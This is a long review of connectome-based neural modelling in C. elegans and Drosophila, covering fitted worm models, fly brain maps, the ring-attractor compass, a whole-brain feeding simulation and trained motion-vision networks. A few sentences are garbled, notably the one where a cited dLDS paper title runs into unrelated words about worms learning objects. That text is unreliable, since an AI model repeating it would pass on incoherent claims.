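Every signal in this network travels along a wire, but an experimenter would wrongly conclude that A's connection to C is silent and that A has a hidden link to D. Dvali's group compared W with R, which can have quite different modules and hubs. Creamer's group used the positions of the connections in W to work out R. The diagram alone is not enough to work out R, because the effect on C depends on numbers that the diagram does not contain.

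Chains alone cannot explain why this model succeeded where the 2023 model failed, because the 2023 model also included them, and one version of it had fitted signs and strengths. The two models were also scored differently. Randi's group measured how close the predicted response sizes came to a perfect score, while Creamer's group adjusted for how poorly the responses reproduce. The 2023 model also kept fixed assumptions about voltages and timing that the later one did not need. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

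The role of wireless signals is also unclear. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", and the lack of any benefit from extra connections supports this. But there are so many routes through the network that a fitted model could reproduce a peptide signal using a chain of synapses that does not carry it in the worm. RID's effect on ADL could be one such signal. The scrambled networks could be fitted in the same way and still did badly, so this cannot be the main reason for the model's success, though it might hide some extrasynaptic signalling. Creamer says that wireless communication may be very important for individual connections, and that variation between worms could lead the group to underestimate it. One test would be to remove the suspected chain in a living worm and see whether the response survives.

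By the test in the first section, the model predicts responses to stimulation very well but does not explain them compactly. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that people cannot tell from the model where the causality comes from. He suggested applying it to a part of the worm that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system, which would show whether its fitted connections agree with the known ones.

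### Fitted models in 2025 and 2026

A smaller model is easier to understand. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, set out to explain why a worm keeps switching between crawling forwards and backwards. They simulated only 15 neurons, including AVA, AVB, AVD and AVE, and took the activity of another 112 directly from recordings. For each of the 15 they wrote

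τ dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + β Σ_j W_ij(x_j − x_i) + Σ_j A_ij σ(x_j)

The first term on the right describes what a neuron does by itself. It gives each neuron two stable states, one with low activity and one with high, and a constant fitted for each neuron makes one more stable than the other. The second term is the current through gap junctions, with weights from the connectome. The third is the input from synapses, where σ sets negative activity to zero and A_ij can be nonzero only if the connectome has that synapse. Morrison and Young estimated the signs and strengths of the synapses from 22 recordings and averaged the results.

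The simulated neurons formed a forward group and a backward group that alternated at irregular intervals, much like those in real worms. Some earlier network models had settled into an endlessly repeating cycle, which real worms do not do. The model also predicts which of the 112 input neurons push the worm forward or backward, and experimenters could test these predictions with a laser.

But the irregular timing may come partly from the recordings. In a real worm, the 15 neurons send signals back to many of the 112, so the recorded inputs probably contain information about which way the worm was about to go. Morrison and Young left out this feedback to keep the model manageable. They also had to leave out PVC, which worms need to escape a touch on the tail, because it was missing from the recordings, so the model explains escape less well than switching.

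Sar and colleagues simulated 279 neurons from the wiring alone, without fitting the model to recorded activity. They stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and grouped those that responded alike. Gap junctions largely determined the groups. The circuits for forward and backward movement fell mostly into separate groups, while sensory circuits spread over several. The main findings held when they replaced the usual assumptions about which neurons inhibit with predictions based on genes.

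The measured communities are less tidy. Of the twelve neurons in Sar's backward circuit that also appear in Dvali's data, six (the AVA, AVD and AVE pairs) share a community, and the other six are spread over three more. The simulation may be too orderly, the measurements too noisy, or both. The measurements should probably count for more when the two disagree, because a simulation that hasn't been fitted to activity is mainly useful for showing what the wiring could produce under stated assumptions.

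Other researchers aim to model more than the head. Morrison and Young mention BAAIWorm, a recent model that connects a detailed neural network to a simulated body and produces realistic forward crawling towards an attractive target. Its builders used machine learning to fit many of the parameters to produce that movement. Because different sets of parameters can produce the same behavior, a property called degeneracy, the model's success is weak evidence about how the worm's own neurons produce crawling.

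A single fitted matrix also assumes that the effect of one neuron on another stays the same. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* objects that worms can learn within a one-minute trial, so an average over trials cannot show how neurons change the animal's behavior from one moment to the next. The alternative is to describe activity as a mixture of several simple linear systems whose proportions vary over time. *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity* reports that the influences between interneurons sometimes shifted without an obvious change in the neurons' activity. It also reports rapid habituation and differences between individual worms. These shifts are inferred from recordings, though, and still need to be confirmed by stimulation.

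### Proposals for complete measurement

Haspel and colleagues propose measuring how every neuron responds to any combination of inputs in any internal state, including signals that arrive without a synapse. Earlier attempts to simulate the worm, such as the OpenWorm project, used good information about its muscles and the physics of swimming but had very little about how one neuron affects another. Haspel's group argue that nobody can infer these effects from behavior or ongoing activity, because of the degeneracy that Prinz's group found in their simulations.

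They believe the job is feasible in *C. elegans* because researchers can identify the same neurons in every animal and so combine the results of many experiments. The signal atlas shows that stimulating neurons one at a time is practical, but combinations are harder. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. At the atlas's rate of one stimulus every 30 seconds for 40 minutes, stimulating each pair together once would take about 570 worms, and stimulating every set of three would take about 57,000. Both figures are for a single internal state with no repeats, but the responses vary so much that repeats would be essential. Experimenters would have to choose their combinations, and the connectome could help them do so, as it did for the touch circuit.

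In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and Körding, who also co-wrote the Haspel proposal, put more weight on a different gap. Biologists already have the worm's wiring, the genes each cell uses, and recordings of responses to stimulation. But these datasets are too small for a model of the whole animal, and they come from different worms. If a neuron responds strongly in one worm and weakly in another, nobody can check whether the two worms had different synapses or different receptors. *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) converts existing datasets to a common format, which makes them easier to pool but cannot solve this problem.

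Boyden and Körding propose stimulating and recording the neurons of a living worm, then preserving the same worm and mapping its wiring and molecules. They would do the mapping with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail. Repeating this in many worms might show how a neuron's molecules determine its responses, and eventually let researchers predict the responses from the molecules alone. That prediction is the most speculative part of the plan, because researchers would first have to learn what each molecule does.

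They also propose a good test of whether such a model works for the right reasons. Researchers would remove an ion channel from a neuron in the model, predict the effect, and then remove the same channel from a living worm by editing its genes. A model that merely imitated the recordings would probably fail. For Haspel's group, a successful model would reproduce the worm's behavior, and how much it varies, under many such interventions.

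## The fly maps and what could be read from them, 2020 to 2026

Worm biologists had their map in 1986 and waited decades for recordings to compare with it. When the first large map of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2020, fly biologists had already named many of the fly's cell types, recorded from some of them, and formed well-supported ideas about what several circuits do.

### Five maps in six years

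| Map | Animal | Coverage | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | Adult female | Much of the central brain, mostly on the right side | About 25,000 |
| Larval brain, 2023 | Female larva, first stage | Whole brain | About 3,000 |
| FlyWire, 2024 | Adult female | Whole brain, including the visual areas | 139,255 |
| BANC, 2026 | Adult female | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916 |
| MaleCNS, 2026 | Adult male | Brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 |

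The hemibrain and MaleCNS teams imaged the face of an uncut block, while the other three teams cut slices. The BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) team collected 7,010 slices on a tape that fits an electron microscope, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. The larval map has about half a million synapses and the FlyWire map about 50 million. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) reports 20 million for the hemibrain.

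The male map came out in September 2026. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* is too generous in calling it the first map of every connection in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male animal, because Cook's group had mapped a male worm in 2019 and none of the fly maps includes gap junctions. The fly maps also leave out neuropeptide signals and measured synapse strengths. BANC and MaleCNS lack the lamina, the first stage of visual processing behind the eye.

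Many chemical synapses are missing too. The BANC team could attach both sides to identified neurons for only 18% of the synapses their software detected. Most of the losses are on the receiving side, where fine twigs have broken off from their neurons in the reconstruction. The losses matter less if they affect all of a neuron's partners about equally, because the relative strengths of its connections would then be preserved. The hemibrain data support this, since the relative strengths of connections between cell types in the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain, hardly changed between stages of proofreading. The data are less reliable for weak connections between individual neurons.

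### What the fly maps add

Fly researchers could make a reasonable guess from the start about which synapses excite and which inhibit, because they had software that predicts transmitters from the images. The BANC team predicted eight transmitters this way, including tyramine and histamine, which earlier software had not covered. A predicted transmitter does not always show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, because glutamate can do either in flies, as in worms.

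The fly maps also come from several animals, and researchers can match cell types between them by shape and connections. The BANC team linked 147,846 neurons to types named in other maps or in the literature. A biologist who has recorded from a cell type in living flies can therefore look up its connections in an animal that nobody recorded from. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that cell counts for each type and strong connections largely agree between FlyWire and the hemibrain. But about a third of the cell types proposed for the hemibrain could not be reliably found in FlyWire, according to Yad and Nabila (2026) in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*.

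The two maps of 2026 include the path from the brain to the muscles. About 1,300 neurons descend from the fly's brain to its nerve cord, and about 1,800 ascend. Earlier maps cut through nearly all of them. To see what affects the motor neurons, the BANC team calculated an "influence" score for every pair of neurons, about 24 billion in all. They assumed a steady signal in one neuron and added up what would reach the other by every route, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. The linear models of the worm use the same kind of sum over chains of connections.

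The strongest sensory influences on motor neurons mostly came from the same part of the body. Leg sensors, for example, mainly influence leg muscles. Longer connections through the neck link these local loops. The team concluded that control of the fly's behavior is distributed, with the brain regions for learning and navigation supervising the loops. However, the influence scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, so an excitatory route and an inhibitory route that cancel out would still score as a strong influence. The team call the scores "no substitute for experiments".

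### How a ring of neurons can hold a direction

Researchers have explained the fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing, more fully from its wiring than any other fly circuit. The theory behind it came from work on mammals. Rats have neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction, and these neurons keep track of turns even in darkness. In the mid-1990s, theorists including William Skaggs and Kechen Zhang proposed that such neurons form a ring attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network returns to after a disturbance. In a ring attractor, neurons that prefer similar directions excite each other, and neurons that prefer different directions inhibit each other. This produces a single bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the ring and stays there without directional input.

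Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the model for a fly that isn't turning as

τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)] φ(h_k) + c

Here h_j is the input to neuron j, θ_j is its preferred direction, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant input. The function φ sets negative values to zero. J_E controls how strongly the connections depend on direction, and J_I is inhibition that all the neurons share.

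A ring of six neurons, 60° apart, is enough to show how this works. With J_E = 4, J_I = −1 and c = 2/3, each neuron excites itself with a strength of 1/2 and its two neighbors with 1/6. It inhibits the neurons two places away with −1/2 and the opposite one with −5/6. All of these patterns then hold themselves in place:

| Direction held | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 60° | Neuron at −60° | Other three |
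|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16° | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30° | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, the neuron at 0° receives 1/2 × 2 from itself, 1/6 from each neighbor and 2/3 from the constant input. The total is 2, so its activity stays at 2. The ring can hold 16° although no neuron prefers that direction, because the balance between the two outer neurons can take any value.

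This works only if the connection strengths are exactly right. If every connection were 1% weaker, the difference between the outer neurons would shrink by 1% in each interval τ, and the bump would slide back to 0°. If every connection were 1% stronger, the bump would slide to 30°. Noorman and colleagues proved that a six-neuron ring can hold every direction at only three values of J_E (2.4, 4 and 12). Theorists had generally assumed that an accurate compass needs very many neurons.

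The bump has to move when the fly turns, so the theory adds two more groups of neurons that copy the bump and send it back slightly shifted, one clockwise and the other counterclockwise. A turn makes one group more active than the other, which moves the bump around the ring.

### The compass before and after the map

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in flies walking on a ball. It appeared in the EPG neurons, or compass neurons, whose fibres divide a doughnut-shaped structure into wedges. As the fly turned, the bump moved around the doughnut, even in darkness. The fly's neurons are physically arranged in a ring, which the theorists had used only as a way of drawing the connections.

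Biologists then identified the shifting neurons by their shapes. Light-microscope images showed that neurons called PEN collect signals where compass neurons send theirs, but return to the doughnut one step to the side. Those from the left half of the brain are offset clockwise and those from the right half counterclockwise. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, proposed that these neurons push the bump, and tested the idea with recordings. The neurons fired more when the fly turned toward the side their cell bodies were on. The difference in activity between the two sides correlated with the fly's turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65 across ten flies. Blocking the PEN neurons' output also disrupted the compass neurons' activity.

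In the same year, Kim, Rouault and colleagues used light to create an artificial bump at a place they chose (*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, 2017). The new bump suppressed the original one, according to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017). The circuit then maintained the new bump, as a ring attractor should. Simulations based on light-microscope anatomy, such as the one in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017), could already reproduce the bump. So most of the explanation was in place three years before the hemibrain.

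Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, used electron microscope images of the brain from Zheng's group to trace the main cell types and observe connections that researchers had previously guessed at. They found that compass neurons in the same wedge contact each other, as many models had assumed. They also found that Δ7 neurons, which biologists already suspected of supplying the inhibition, synapse directly onto the compass neurons. Each Δ7 neuron receives input from compass neurons over much of the ring and sends its output to those in a different part. If Δ7 neurons suppress activity away from the bump, they should be most active on the opposite side. The group imaged the activity of both types at once and found the two bumps 180° apart.

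The group also blocked the compass neurons' output. If these neurons merely copied the fly's direction from somewhere else, their bump should have survived. Instead it disappeared, and activity rose and fell around the whole ring as the fly turned. The wiring also held some surprises. Δ7 neurons strongly contact one another, which the simple theory does not require, and several cell types seem to share the jobs of exciting and inhibiting. In 2023 modellers were still comparing possible sources of the inhibition. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) did this with simulations built on the connectome.

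### How much of the compass follows from its wiring

Someone who had only the connection matrix could have found the ring. Yad and Nabila placed the compass neurons around a circle using only their connections. In the two flies with independent anatomical labels, the positions agreed with the labels at 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 to 0.55 for shuffled data. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) used a similar method and found that inhibition through Δ7 is strongest between compass neurons on opposite sides of the ring and weakest between close neighbors. Someone who knew the theory would probably have suspected a ring attractor. The matrix would not have shown what the ring tracks, though the ring's inputs from the visual system would have been a clue. Biologists had to watch the bump while a fly turned to find that out.

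Deriving the activity itself requires numbers that the map lacks. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, asked which ring attractors are compatible with the measured synapse counts. They averaged the compass and Δ7 wiring into eight equal units and left four numbers free, one for each kind of connection (compass to compass, compass to Δ7, Δ7 to compass and Δ7 to Δ7). They derived which values would let a bump rest at any angle. Three kinds of solution match the recorded activity of the compass neurons but predict different activity in Δ7. This is degeneracy, as in the crab's stomach, but here there are few enough possibilities that recordings from Δ7 could distinguish between them.

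Averaging the wiring makes the problem easier because it smooths out irregularities in the real connections. In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) kept the raw connection matrix. They trained a model to find the missing properties, such as synaptic gains, thresholds and time constants, but allowed only one set of values for each cell type. There are far fewer cell types than neurons, so training could not have corrected each neuron separately. The model maintained a bump and moved it accurately over a range of turning speeds. This is good evidence that the wiring supports a compass with only modest tuning. It doesn't show that the fly uses the same values, which came from training, not measurement. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* adds a further check by giving scrambled wiring the same tuning.

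Yad and Nabila found a more worrying problem when they trained networks on the compass wiring of four flies, from the hemibrain, FlyWire, BANC and MaleCNS. The networks that learned the task held a direction with an error of 0.3° to 1.6°. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°, for the same reason that the six-neuron ring drifts. When they moved a trained network onto another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82° to 92°, compared with 90° for random guessing. Refitting about 30 numbers, one per cell type, lowered the median error only to 57°, even for networks trained with noise to make them sturdier.

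Some of the measured differences between flies may come from the reconstruction rather than from biology. Yad and Nabila compared two versions of FlyWire in which different software had detected the synapses in the same brain. On their main measure, the two versions differed about 80% as much as the two most similar flies differed from each other. A model can therefore depend on details of the reconstruction as well as on the animal.

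Duan and colleagues describe their model's compass as robust, while Yad and Nabila's networks were fragile, perhaps because the two groups trained their models differently. A living fly's synapses are unlikely to stay constant to within 1%, so the fly must either keep adjusting its circuit or tolerate some error. Recordings suggest that it tolerates some. Yad and Nabila found that the bump in real flies drifts gradually in darkness. Noorman and colleagues saw little drift while flies paused, and no sign that the bump slid towards particular directions, as it would in a badly tuned small ring.

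The explanation of the compass is one of the best in this field by the test in the first section. A person can grasp it in a few sentences, it assigns a job to each main cell type, and it correctly predicted what would happen when researchers added a second bump. But most of the explanation came from theory and recordings, and the map mainly confirmed and corrected the details.

### Steering, and following a smell upwind

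The maps did more to guide research on how the fly uses its compass. In a 2017 model based on bee brains, insects steer by comparing shifted copies of their heading with a goal. The hemibrain showed which fly cells could do this. Two groups of PFL3 cells and one of PFL2 cells connect the compass system to neurons that control walking, and their wiring shifts the heading signal by about 120° from one group to the next.

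The geometry suggests what each group does. Let e be the angle between the fly's heading and its goal, positive when the fly points too far right. If each group responds to the match between its shifted heading and the goal, the right-turning PFL3 cells follow cos(e + 60°), the left-turning ones follow cos(e − 60°), and PFL2 follows cos(e − 180°). The difference between the PFL3 groups is

cos(e + 60°) − cos(e − 60°) ≈ −1.73 sin e

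A fly pointing 30° too far left therefore gets a right-turn signal of about 0.87. The signal is zero when the fly faces the goal or directly away from it, but only the heading toward the goal is stable. PFL2 is most active when the fly faces away from the goal, so it could strengthen the turn when the error is large. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (2024) recorded from the cells and stimulated them during navigation, and the results supported these roles.

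The explanation depends on whether PFL3 cells excite or inhibit their targets. Some earlier studies had assumed that they inhibit, but transmitter predictions indicated that they release acetylcholine and therefore excite. With the same connections, inhibition would reverse the turning signal and give PFL2 nearly the opposite role, because the fly would settle where PFL2 is most active instead of least active.

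In another case, researchers used the map to find a cell type that biologists had not connected with how flies walk upwind when they smell food. Biologists knew of separate pathways for odor and wind direction, but not where the two meet. For *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* (2022), researchers started from 15 kinds of odor-carrying neuron in the hemibrain, looked for cells two synapses further on, and found that the odor and wind pathways meet at cells called hΔC. Imaging then showed that hΔC cells respond to wind direction when an odor is present, and flies with these cells silenced were worse at staying pointed upwind. Chalfie's group used the same method on the worm's touch circuit.

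### Why the fly may be an easy case

The central complex is unusually orderly. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* describes its repeated columns and layers, with different columns representing different directions around the fly. An explanation of one column therefore largely applies to the others, whereas most cell types in the worm have only two or three members. Many of its cell types are also recognizable in every fly, and sometimes in other insects, so the hemibrain researchers could draw on decades of experiments. Genetic tools let them switch off a chosen cell type and see what changes. Fly wiring is also much sparser than the worm's, so the map rules out far more explanations.

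Other parts of the fly brain are harder to understand from their wiring. In the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, Dorkenwald and colleagues note that the main neurons vary a lot between animals and that some of their connections are close to random. Even the compass can't be fully understood from its wiring. To use a landmark, the fly has to associate what it sees with a position of the bump, and models from 2017 and 2019 suggest that it learns this by changing the strengths of synapses from visual neurons onto compass neurons. If these models are right, two flies could have the same connections and still set their compasses differently by the same landmark.

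## Predicting neural activity from the fly's wiring, 2024 to 2026

For the fly's compass, theory and recordings came before the wiring map. In 2024 two groups instead started from the map and used it to predict neural activity. One simulated almost the whole fly brain with hardly any tuning. The other simulated part of the visual system and used machine learning to estimate the parameters missing from the map. Both compared their predictions with experiments on living flies.

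### A brain of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. They modelled each one as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs until its voltage reaches a threshold, fires a spike and resets. It is "leaky" because its voltage drifts back to a resting value when no input arrives. The equations are

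dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i and g_i is its recent input from other neurons, both in millivolts. The constant T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage follows the input, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. When neuron j spikes, g_i changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

w_ij = ±0.275 mV × (number of synapses from j to i)

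with a plus sign if j is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. Every neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. It then returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

If one neuron contacts another through ten synapses, a single spike adds 2.75 millivolts to g_i, but this increase fades so quickly that the voltage rises by at most 0.43 millivolts. A resting neuron fires only if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses. With steady input from neurons firing 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough to bring the voltage to threshold.

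Real neurons differ in all of these properties. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same values, mostly taken from earlier recordings and models of flies. They took the signs from the predicted transmitters, as Dorkenwald's group had, and also counted dopamine and serotonin as excitatory. They adjusted only the 0.275, setting it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one motor neuron, MN9, to about 80% of its maximum rate. Mineault calls this the most minimal way to turn a connectome into a simulation.

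### Predicting feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, its long feeding mouthpart, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. This circuit suited the FlyWire map because the taste neurons and the motor neurons of the mouth both connect within the brain. Most other behaviors depend on neurons that run to the nerve cord, which the map does not cover.

Biologists already knew of ten classes of neuron that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its proboscis when activated. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. Earlier experiments had also shown that the fly needs five of the ten to respond normally to sugar. Only three of these five cut MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced individually in the simulation.

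The largest test covered 106 cell types in the feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each type with light in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause it, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types it had ruled out also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because most types in the region don't move the proboscis. Finding 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm, is more impressive.

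Some of the predictions were new. Biologists had suggested that one group of taste neurons, labelled by the receptor Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9. They could cancel the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could cancel both. Experiments with living flies confirmed all of these predictions. They were risky because they contradicted the neurons' presumed role and specified how the neurons' effect would depend on the strength of the sugar.

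The model also predicted that sugar and water use largely the same pathway. At matched levels of MN9 activity, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. The group silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted a fly needs to respond to water, and silencing five of them reduced the response. They also silenced five water-responsive types that the model predicted were unnecessary, and silencing four of those made no significant difference.

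They also tested the simulation on a separate circuit, which controls grooming of the antennae. They activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons at the base of the antenna and looked for cells that could drive aDN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. Only four other neurons could, two of them very weakly, and the two stronger ones were already known members of the circuit. They then looked at an interneuron called aBN1, which receives 103 synapses from one group of touch neurons and 78 from another. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both should activate it. Calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

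Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% held. Excluding the 106 cell types, for which "no" was usually the right answer, 84% held. This is a very good result for a model with one adjustable number.

### What the feeding model leaves out

Two of the failures have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom is inhibitory, and it strongly contacts another inhibitory neuron, which contacts a neuron that drives MN9. In a living fly, Phantom probably works by silencing that second inhibitory neuron. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence.

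The other failure involved Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding but that seemed unimportant in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity of a gene that it would need to make neuropeptides, the flies' feeding response fell, just as it does when Usnea is silenced. The fly brain thus seems to use extrasynaptic signalling similar to what Randi's group found in the worm.

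The model also leaves out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and changes in the animal's internal state. In a living fly, hunger mainly changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of their targets respond, while thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. In the model, an experimenter can only imitate these states by choosing how fast the taste neurons fire. The model also cannot learn, because its connection strengths never change.

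The tests covered only the first movement of feeding and the grooming of the antennae. Another group has used the model to find neurons that regulate walking, but flight and courtship remain untested. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates and say it may simulate precise timing poorly. They rely instead on comparisons, such as whether increasing bitter input reduces MN9 activity.

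They also tested how much the results depended on their assumptions. Reducing the 0.275 value by 30% lowered the accuracy from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% lowered the accuracy to 88%. With inhibition 50% stronger or 50% weaker, accuracy was 88% or 89%. The results depended more on which neurotransmitters were treated as excitatory or inhibitory. When they treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and the model wrongly predicted movement for 16% of the cell types that don't move the proboscis, up from 1%.

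### Training a visual system to see motion

The second group tried to find the missing numbers instead of assuming that they were all the same. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits behind the fly's eye that detect motion. These circuits consist of repeated columns, each receiving light from one small patch of the scene. The group combined maps of small pieces of the visual system and repeated the wiring across 721 columns, which gave a network of 45,669 neurons from 64 cell types. Many neurons near the eye do not spike, so the model uses a continuous voltage:

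τ_i dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_i^rest + Σ_j α_ij σ_ij N_ij f(V_j) + e_i

N_ij, the synapse count from the map, and σ_ij, the sign, stayed fixed. The group mostly inferred the signs from the genes active in each cell type. The function f sets negative values to zero, and e_i is the light reaching the photoreceptors. The unknowns are τ_i, which sets how fast a neuron responds, its resting voltage V_i^rest, and α_ij, the strength of a single synapse. Neurons of the same type share τ_i and V_i^rest, and connections between the same two types share α_ij, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. A network of this size in which any neuron could connect to any other would have about 2.2 billion.

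Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement at every point in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small separate network, the decoder, turned the neurons' activity into this estimate. The decoder received only the activity at the current instant, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the simulated fly neurons had to compare the present image with earlier ones. The training used no recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times because different sets of numbers might solve the task equally well.

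They then compared the trained models with recordings from 26 published studies. Most of the fly's visual neurons respond more strongly either to light getting brighter (ON) or to light getting darker (OFF). Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median prediction of the 50 models was right for all of them. The model that scored best on the task got 30 right.

The group also predicted which cells detect motion. In a fly, the first neurons that respond to the direction of movement are T4 and T5. T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark edges, and each has four subtypes, one each for up, down, left and right. The models correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are selective for direction and that the neurons feeding into them are not. The group estimated that 19 cell types receive the lopsided input that direction selectivity requires, but the models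 predicted selectivity in only 12, so the predictions did not follow simply from local wiring. One of the 12, TmY3, receives no input from the known motion detectors and might belong to a separate motion pathway.

The models also made errors. Tm4, one of the neurons that feed into T5, becomes less active when a small spot brightens, but the best group of models predicted the opposite. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested the 50 published models on a visual illusion. Flies shown a stationary pattern of repeated light-to-dark gradients turn as if it were moving, and they turn the other way if the pattern is reversed. For each version of the pattern, only three of the 50 models responded as flies do, and no model responded correctly to both.

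### Opposite directions with almost the same score

The models' most revealing disagreement concerned T4c, the subtype that responds to bright edges moving upwards. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 models by how their T4c neurons responded to film clips and found three groups:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
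| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

All the models have identical wiring and synapse signs, but in some of them T4c prefers the opposite direction of motion from the real neuron. Their task error, which measures how far the estimated motion was from the true motion, was only 0.4% higher than that of the models with the correct preference.

Both groups of models detect direction in the same way but with different neurons. T4c receives quick excitation from the middle of its patch of the scene and slower inhibition from Mi4 above and Mi9 below. In the fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. A bright edge moving down therefore reaches Mi4's side first, and the slow inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. A bright edge moving up triggers the excitation before the inhibition, so T4c responds. In the backwards models, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped preferences, so a bright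 edge triggers inhibition from below instead and T4c prefers downward motion. The decoder can learn to read the reversed signal, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct it.

Lappalainen and colleagues point out that the correct group had the lowest error. Across all 50 models, lower error correlated with more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (0.60). They suggest using task error to decide which models to trust. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested this by training new sets of models under nominally identical conditions. The groups with the lowest error did not reliably match the fly, and small differences in the scores could change their order. A gap of 0.4% is therefore probably too small to identify the right mechanism.

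The problem extends beyond T4c. Dhawan measured the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each of the 50 models. Only 190 of the 400 directions were within 45° of that subtype's preferred direction in the fly. Random directions would give about 100. The wiring and the task therefore carry information about direction, but a prediction from any one model is unreliable.

The models also differ in how much they depend on these neurons. When Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5, 40 of the 50 models failed on most of the test clips, while two still performed well. The test is slightly biased against the models, because silencing T4 and T5 also removes eight of the 34 cell types that the decoder reads. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat one trained model as an account of how the fly sees motion. The wiring permits several mechanisms, which is an example of degeneracy,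 and the score does not show which one the fly uses.

### How a few recordings can narrow the possibilities

Recording from T4c would show which direction of motion it prefers, and that one measurement would also narrow the models' predictions for other neurons. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion, those models also had the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

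Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the question with pairs of simulated networks. One network, the "teacher", stands in for a brain. The other, the "student", has the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons. A simple network of this general kind is

τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + g_i φ(Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i)

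where x_i is the activity of neuron i and φ is a fixed function. The student has W, the connections, but has to find the gains g_i, which set how strongly each neuron responds, and the biases b_i, which shift its threshold. With 1,000 neurons, W has a million entries and there are only 2,000 gains and biases. This is still more than enough for two networks with the same W to behave very differently.

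Beiran and Litwin-Kumar recorded some of the teacher's neurons and adjusted the student until its versions of those neurons matched. Matching a small number was enough for the student to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. Without the connectome, the student could not predict it.

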